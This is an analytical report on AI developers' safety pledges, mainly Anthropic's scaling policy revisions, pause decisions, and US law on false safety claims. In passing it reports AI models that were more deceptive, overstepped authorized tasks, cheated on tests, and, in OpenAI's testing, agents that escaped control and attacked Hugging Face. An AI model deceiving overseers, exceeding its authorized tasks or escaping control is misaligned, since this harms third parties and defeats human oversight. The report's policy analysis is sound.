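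### How Anthropic's pause became conditional

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised to pause training or hold back a model whenever the model's abilities outgrew the company's safety measures. It defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also wrote in a footnote that danger from other companies' models would not make danger from its own acceptable.

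Two other passages from 2023 look important now. In one, Anthropic said it would "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". In the other, it said it expected to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

The table is based mainly on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July version.

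| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind; test at least every three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Pause kept; fixed tests give way to a general argument that the model is far from the danger line; test every six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
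| 3.0 | February 2026 | No unilateral promise to pause; adds public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all those with regular clearance |

SaferAI lowered its grade for the policy from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the October 2024 rewrite, because Anthropic had replaced measurable thresholds with looser descriptions. That moved the company into the "weak" category with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In its 2025 ratings, which used percentages, SaferAI again scored Anthropic lower than in its first assessment. But the central promise stayed in the policy until 2026. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically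 dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. It now lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list is stricter, and the company says it cannot commit to following it unilaterally.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement the same day:

- Its tests no longer gave clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high either.
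- The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the regulation it had hoped for had not come.
- Some of the safeguards it would need for more powerful models were probably beyond any single company. A RAND report had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, the company added that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

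The point about security is the most persuasive of these. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the later safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, and it deserves some credit for changing the promise openly instead. The unclear tests are a weaker reason. They make an automatic trigger hard to design, but a company unsure whether its model is dangerous has just as much reason to wait. Anthropic could have made the argument about rivals in 2023, but it made the promise anyway, and in 2026 it said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

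Anthropic replaced the pause with conditional commitments. The first applies if it has a model that could do the work of its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or something of similar significance, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but it will stop waiting if it loses its lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has good safeguards. It will then match those safeguards, delaying if necessary. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a pause would matter most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

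The new version is stricter in some ways. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge in it when a model poses significant risk. If its main justification for going ahead is that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve. But the July version no longer includes the company's 2023 promise to plan its finances for a pause. Four months later, five state officials asked the company to report how delays would affect its revenue and debts.

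The experts on the Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. The Index's experts blamed Anthropic in particular, because its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but still gave its framework the best grade, a B−.

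People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), defended the change on the grounds that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that readers could easily have got the impression that the policy was a binding promise. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had encouraged that impression by telling him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, also describe the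 old policy as a commitment to pause.

Karnofsky is right that Anthropic reserved the power to make changes. But the exception Anthropic described in 2023 was for a rogue state about to cause a disaster, which is a far more extreme case than ordinary commercial rivals with weaker safeguards.

This history shows why a promise to pause is a poor signal on its own. A careless company that can later revise the promise expects to give up almost nothing by making it, but immediately gains trust, recruits and investment. Anthropic may have been entirely sincere in 2023, but an outsider could not have distinguished it from a company that was not.

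On the day Anthropic published the new policy, it also received Hegseth's ultimatum over military use, which it later rejected at great expense. The company evidently keeps some commitments under pressure. A grader who looked only at the scaling policy would miss this, while a customer who looked only at the Pentagon dispute might wrongly conclude that Anthropic never gives way.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

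On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They also say the company has quietly weakened its pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

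The statement is three sentences long and cites no evidence, so readers have to look for it elsewhere.

The charge that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI is largely accurate. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not get its models to improve their successors, and several experts on the Index independently described both Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's defence, set out in its scaling policy, is that responsible developers who fall behind also lose the ability to do safety research and influence others. That may be true, but any developer can say it, including one that simply wants to win. It also doesn't address the signatories' complaint, which is that Anthropic is racing at all, whatever its reasons.

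The prospectus largely confirms that Anthropic uses safety as branding, because it lists the company's "safety-focused positioning" as something that may attract customers. But advertising a real strength is not misconduct, so the criticism has force only if the safety work falls short of the advertising. The claim in the statement's introduction that Anthropic "uniquely" presents itself as an AI safety company goes too far, because Safe Superintelligence does so in its name.

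Anthropic has weakened its pledges, as its own change log shows. The company announced the February rewrite with a long explanation, so it is unfair to say it made that change "quietly". The word better fits some of the smaller changes, such as the one on insiders in May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied the stricter security standard to its models.

The evidence is weakest for the charge that Anthropic's lobbying is self-serving. Anthropic has championed laws that make developers publish safety frameworks, which are easier for it to comply with than for a rival that has never written one. It also gains if the public comes to see its own practices as the legal standard. But these laws bind Anthropic too, and California, New York and Illinois aimed theirs at large developers, so they are poorly suited to shutting out start-ups. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic also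 asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The Future of Life Institute did not include Anthropic when it named companies whose stance on legislation did not match their leaders' public statements.

The signatories probably disagree about what is wrong with the lobbying. They include the heads of groups that want to halt AI development and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of speeding it up. The heads of those groups are likely to think that Anthropic asks for too little regulation, while Verdon is likely to think it asks for too much. The term "self-serving" is vague enough for both sides to sign.

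Some signatories have interests in the matter. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has been an adviser to xAI. Many others, such as the mathematicians Peter Scholze and James Maynard, have no obvious commercial stake.

The people who signed a statement in November that Anthropic is not safe included Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded companies for its Index. The Index had ranked Anthropic first in July. These positions are consistent if "safe" is an absolute standard that no developer meets. Krueger had criticized all AI companies in the institute's July summary, calling their lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A bank that has to buy a model from somebody needs the ranking, while the absolute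 judgment is more useful to a legislator deciding whether anyone should be building such systems.

### What a delay is worth as evidence

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each would act only if the other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Such an agreement could be very valuable, but the endorsements are almost no evidence that a company is careful, because a careless company could make the same offer and expect never to have to honour it.

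Actual delays are better evidence because the company gives something up to make them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller experiments continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

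The delay separates careful companies from careless ones only if it costs a careless company more than looking careful is worth. A careful company loses less by delaying, because it values the safety work it gets done in the meantime. But the reward for looking careful may be large enough to make the delay worthwhile for a careless company too. Suppose that looking careful adds 1% to Anthropic's value. At the $965 billion valuation of its last private round, that is $9.7 billion. At June's rate of $47 billion a year, two to three days of revenue is $260 million to $390 million, and even six weeks is only $5.4 billion. The true cost of a late model is hard to estimate and could be higher if customers left for a rival. On these figures, though, a careless company that had just listed its shares and was facing a hostile petition would also have announced the delay.

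Six weeks of security work during the delay could still prevent a theft, whether or not the announcement impressed anyone. The policy Anthropic adopted in February did not clearly require it to wait, so the delay is also some evidence that the company still slows down without a binding promise, though it can stop doing so at any time.

Amodei announced two other steps that may be more informative. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause has no fixed end, so a company with poor filters would have to wait longer than one with good filters. It works as a signal only if someone outside the company can check that the filters improved before the next release. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This delay directly addresses the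 charge of racing, although two weeks per model is a small concession.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

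A rule of shelving models that fail alignment tests can meet the separation condition, because a careless company's models fail more often. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of a careful company's models fail and 50% of a careless company's do, and that each failure costs six weeks of sales. The rule then costs the careful company an average of 0.6 weeks of sales per model, and the careless company three weeks. If a reputation for following the rule is worth two weeks of sales per model, only the careful company gains by adopting it.

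Several things weaken this in OpenAI's case. The company wrote the tests and set the pass mark, and a careless developer could avoid the cost by setting a lower one. The experts on the Index also criticized OpenAI because its leaders can override its internal safety advisers, so it might still release the next model that fails. A model that oversteps its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a reason to hold it back even if it cared only about sales. The cost was limited too, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

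Even so, OpenAI's shelving of its model is probably better evidence than Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's announcement contained nothing embarrassing, whereas OpenAI had to admit that it had trained a flagship model that failed its own alignment standards. The successor also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, as one would expect if OpenAI used the extra weeks to fix the problem. OpenAI could make the next such decision more informative by publishing the pass mark before it runs the tests, so that outsiders would know if it had lowered the standard to let a model through.

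## When a safety claim is legally false

US law punishes false statements made to sell products or shares, and it treats safety claims like any others. But a claim can be exaggerated, or even insincere, without being legally false, and vague claims are the hardest to challenge. If a company published a pass mark in advance, a court could compare it with what the company did.

### What the accuser has to prove

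Every deception case needs a factual statement that is false or misleading. A true statement can mislead if the company leaves out something that changes its meaning. The statement must also be material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable customer or investor. What else must be proved depends on who is suing.

| Who sues | Intent to mislead | Reliance on the statement | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
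| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), on behalf of customers | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Needed only for the more serious charges | Not needed | Not needed |
| Investors suing over a prospectus | Not needed | Usually not needed | Needed |
| Investors suing for fraud | Needed, or recklessness | Needed, though courts often presume it | Needed |

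Investors have the best chance of winning a lawsuit over a false safety claim when the claim is in a prospectus, because they don't have to prove that the company knew it was false. If a false safety claim in Anthropic's prospectus came to light and the shares fell to 10% below their $83 offer price, buyers could claim up to $8.30 a share, or about $8.1 billion for all 980 million shares. They would probably get much less, because each buyer has to show that their shares came from the offering, and the company can argue that something else caused the fall.

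A business customer has a harder time. A bank that sues its chatbot vendor over a sales claim usually has to show that it relied on the claim and lost money as a result, and the vendor will point to the disclaimers in the contract.

State attorneys general can generally sue without proving either, and some can also act against conduct that involves no false statement. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that New York has long banned deceptive business practices and now also bans "unfair" and "abusive" ones. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

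### Four sentences, from puffery to fact

Courts call praise puffery when it is too vague to count as a factual claim. The usual test is whether anyone could prove it true or false.

| Sentence | Usual treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Puffery | No test could show it to be false, and nearly every company says it |
| "Our safest model" | In between | It compares the model with earlier ones, but on a scale the company has not named |
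| "99.9% accurate" | Fact | Anyone with suitable test data can check it |
| "We will pause if X" | Promise | It concerns the future, so it is false only if the company did not mean it at the time |

The claim "our safest model" becomes more like a statement of fact as the company adds detail. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model "by a significant margin" in a document full of test scores, so a reader would reasonably expect the scores to support the claim. Adding "we believe" protects a company only partly. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that an opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. Under that rule, a developer that sincerely called a model its safest could still mislead investors if it didn't disclose that it had never tested the older ones.

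A broken promise is much harder to punish as a false statement, because the plaintiff needs evidence that the company didn't mean the promise when it made it, such as an internal message saying that it would never pause. A company that meant the promise and later changed its mind has not committed fraud, however many people relied on the promise.

Courts have often excused general statements about integrity in other industries. Investors who sued Goldman Sachs over conflicts of interest in its mortgage deals cited statements such as "integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business". The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that judges should consider how generic a statement is when they decide whether it affected the share price. Two years later, an appeals court stopped the investors from suing as a group, and few of them could afford to sue alone.

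General safety claims are riskier when the company knows of a specific danger. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, Boeing said the model was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Although that sounds like puffery, according to the SEC, Boeing already knew that one of the plane's flight-control systems posed a safety problem and was working on a fix. A second MAX crashed in March 2019. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the SEC's case, without admitting or denying the findings.

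Figures and certificates also make safety claims easier to disprove. Massey Energy, a coal company, had told investors that safety came first and published accident rates to support this. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, investors alleged that the rates were false. The judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million. Vale, a Brazilian mining company, assured investors that auditors had certified its dams as stable. One of the dams collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had obtained the certificates dishonestly, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. An AI vendor that advertised a certificate it had obtained with invented evidence would be in a similar position.

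### Error rates, bias and missing AI

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that uses generative AI to summarize patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied this but settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. For five years, it must explain how it defines and calculates any such figure or have an independent auditor check it, and it must warn customers about known harmful uses of its products.

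The settlement did not establish the true error rate. To be 95% confident that it was below 1 in 100,000, someone would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. They would also have needed a definition of "severe", because a company can lower its rate by narrowing the definition. A hospital may therefore gain more from the company's duty to explain the figure than it would have from a fine.

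IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim. In government tests, the error rates of its algorithms varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The company settled without paying anything, but it may not make such claims again without competent testing.

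The word "zero" made IntelliVision's claim easy to attack, but people disagree about what "bias" means. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who later became its chairman, argued that a company that uses an ambiguous word without defining it must be able to support its claim under every meaning a reasonable customer might give the word. By that reasoning, a developer that promised "zero safety risk" without defining "safety" would need evidence about misuse, alignment and data protection.

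Other cases have concerned AI washing, which means making false or exaggerated statements to investors or customers about what an AI product is or does.

| Company | What it claimed | What regulators alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv (FTC, 2024) | Its AI scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items | A scanner in a school missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
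| Workado (FTC, 2025) | It detects AI-written text with 98% accuracy | An independent test on general text found 53% | No payment; it must have evidence for such claims |
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Its AI uses clients' data to choose investments | It had no such ability | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
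| Presto (SEC, 2025) | Its AI takes restaurant orders without human help | Most orders needed a person | No penalty, partly because of its poor finances |
| Nate (SEC and prosecutors, 2025) | Its app completes online purchases automatically | Workers did it by hand | Civil and criminal charges against the founder |

The SEC's cases were mostly about whether the AI existed or did the work, which is much easier to prove than whether a model behaves well when unmonitored. Workado's case is more useful to someone buying a chatbot. The company had trained its detector on academic writing, so an accuracy figure that may have been reasonable for student essays was badly wrong for other text. A bank that sees "99.9% accurate" should ask what questions the vendor tested and whether they resemble the ones the bank's customers will ask.

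The FTC's settlements with IntelliVision and Workado involved no money, partly because the agency can seldom fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, it also usually cannot get refunds by going straight to court. A company that breaks an FTC order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

### The suits against OpenAI

Frontier developers now face similar accusations. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, and eight states filed suits under their consumer protection laws in October (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). Kampmark (2026), in *Defective Products*, writes that the eight coordinated their suits and accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable and appropriate for teenagers. "Safe" and "reliable" could be puffery on their own, but "appropriate for teenagers"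 is more specific and would matter to a parent.

Arkansas is seeking fines of $10,000 per violation and a pause in OpenAI's testing of advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The pause could cost OpenAI far more than the fines.

California's suit concerns claims closer to those developers make to businesses and investors. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). It concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. By OpenAI's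 own account, it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

"Strict control" is open to argument, but "constant oversight" is a claim about process, and OpenAI's records should show whether anyone was watching. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, reported that OpenAI responded by saying it has improved safety since the summer, which does not address whether its earlier statements were true.

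California also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). Those disclosures would be misleading if OpenAI presented them as a complete list, but probably not if it presented them as examples.

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and he complains that it answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state with legal power to demand records can struggle to check a developer's statements. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, quoted him that month saying his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

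The state could win without proving deception, because it also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, and that charge does not depend on what the company said. Four nonprofits took a similar approach in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are suing under a California law that covers unfair and unlawful conduct as well as false claims. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they themselves lost money or property.

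### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act make a framework binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. If a developer promises in its framework to pause under certain conditions and then breaks that promise, the state no longer has to prove that the company was insincere when it made it.

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe and how it manages risks from models used only internally. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework, and their results. If the developer changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

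SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption covers only statements, so it does not excuse a developer for breaking its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act has a nearly identical ban. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table compares SB 53 with the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

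| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the fine | The attorney general | The attorney general |
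| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York's wording gives a developer less room to be vague. But both states softened earlier versions of their laws. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. New York's earlier text, still available in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026), allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

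Both laws cover only catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a listed cause, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading human control. A false claim about how often the bank's chatbot misquotes fees would fall outside both laws, as would most sales material. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined.

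The duty to report incidents is narrow too. An incident generally counts only if someone dies or is hurt, if a catastrophe happens, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

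### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has made the most detailed public accusation under SB 53. It claims that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. OpenAI promised in it to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentions the tiers.

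If OpenAI did not assign the tiers, it seems to have broken its framework. If it did, its system cards may still not have met the duty to publish a summary of the results. OpenAI told Fortune that it is "confident" it complies. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and says the newer document explains how its existing practices fit legal requirements. That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest risk rating, but much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

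Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. The title page of Bonta's complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, although the unfair competition law can also be used against violations of other laws. The maximum penalty for three violations of SB 53 is $3 million, or about an hour of OpenAI's revenue at the rate Rolfes listed in June. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for one. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so the total could be far higher if a court counted violations by user.

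### Whether companies will promise less

A reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Saying nothing in interviews and blog posts is safer than saying something a prosecutor might later call misleading. The law on puffery adds to this incentive, since "we take safety seriously" is unlikely to get a company into trouble, while publishing an error rate led Texas to investigate Pieces.

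Under SB 53, a large developer can't stay silent on any of the ten topics its framework has to cover. But the framework can cover them in phrases such as "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks in 2025. California still has to settle how detailed frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with transparency, on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

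Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing fits the worry, but the company gave other reasons, and the law would have let it rewrite the promise anyway. How the companies organize their documents is better evidence. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and keeps it separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, much as OpenAI has two frameworks. A company that does this can argue that its more ambitious promises are voluntary. It still can't legally lie about them, because the ban covers any statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

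The reply to the worry is that penalties make the remaining promises more believable. A careless company will keep a promise for fear of a fine only if

*chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the promise*

With a 50% chance of being caught (an invented figure) and a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $500,000, which gives a company a financial reason to keep any promise that costs less than that. Assigning and publishing a risk tier probably costs less. Pausing costs far more. Six weeks of Anthropic's revenue, at June's rate, is $5.4 billion, or 5,400 times the maximum fine. So the fine makes promises about paperwork more believable but adds almost nothing to the credibility of a promise to pause. Bad publicity, lost customers and court orders could add more, and California is asking for a court order against OpenAI.

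A large customer can still use the law when it negotiates. If a developer says it would hold back a dangerous model, the customer can ask whether that promise is in the framework SB 53 requires the developer to follow. The developer may have a good reason to leave it out, such as needing room to adapt as tests improve. But if the promise is left out, the customer should treat it as something the developer can drop without breaking the law.
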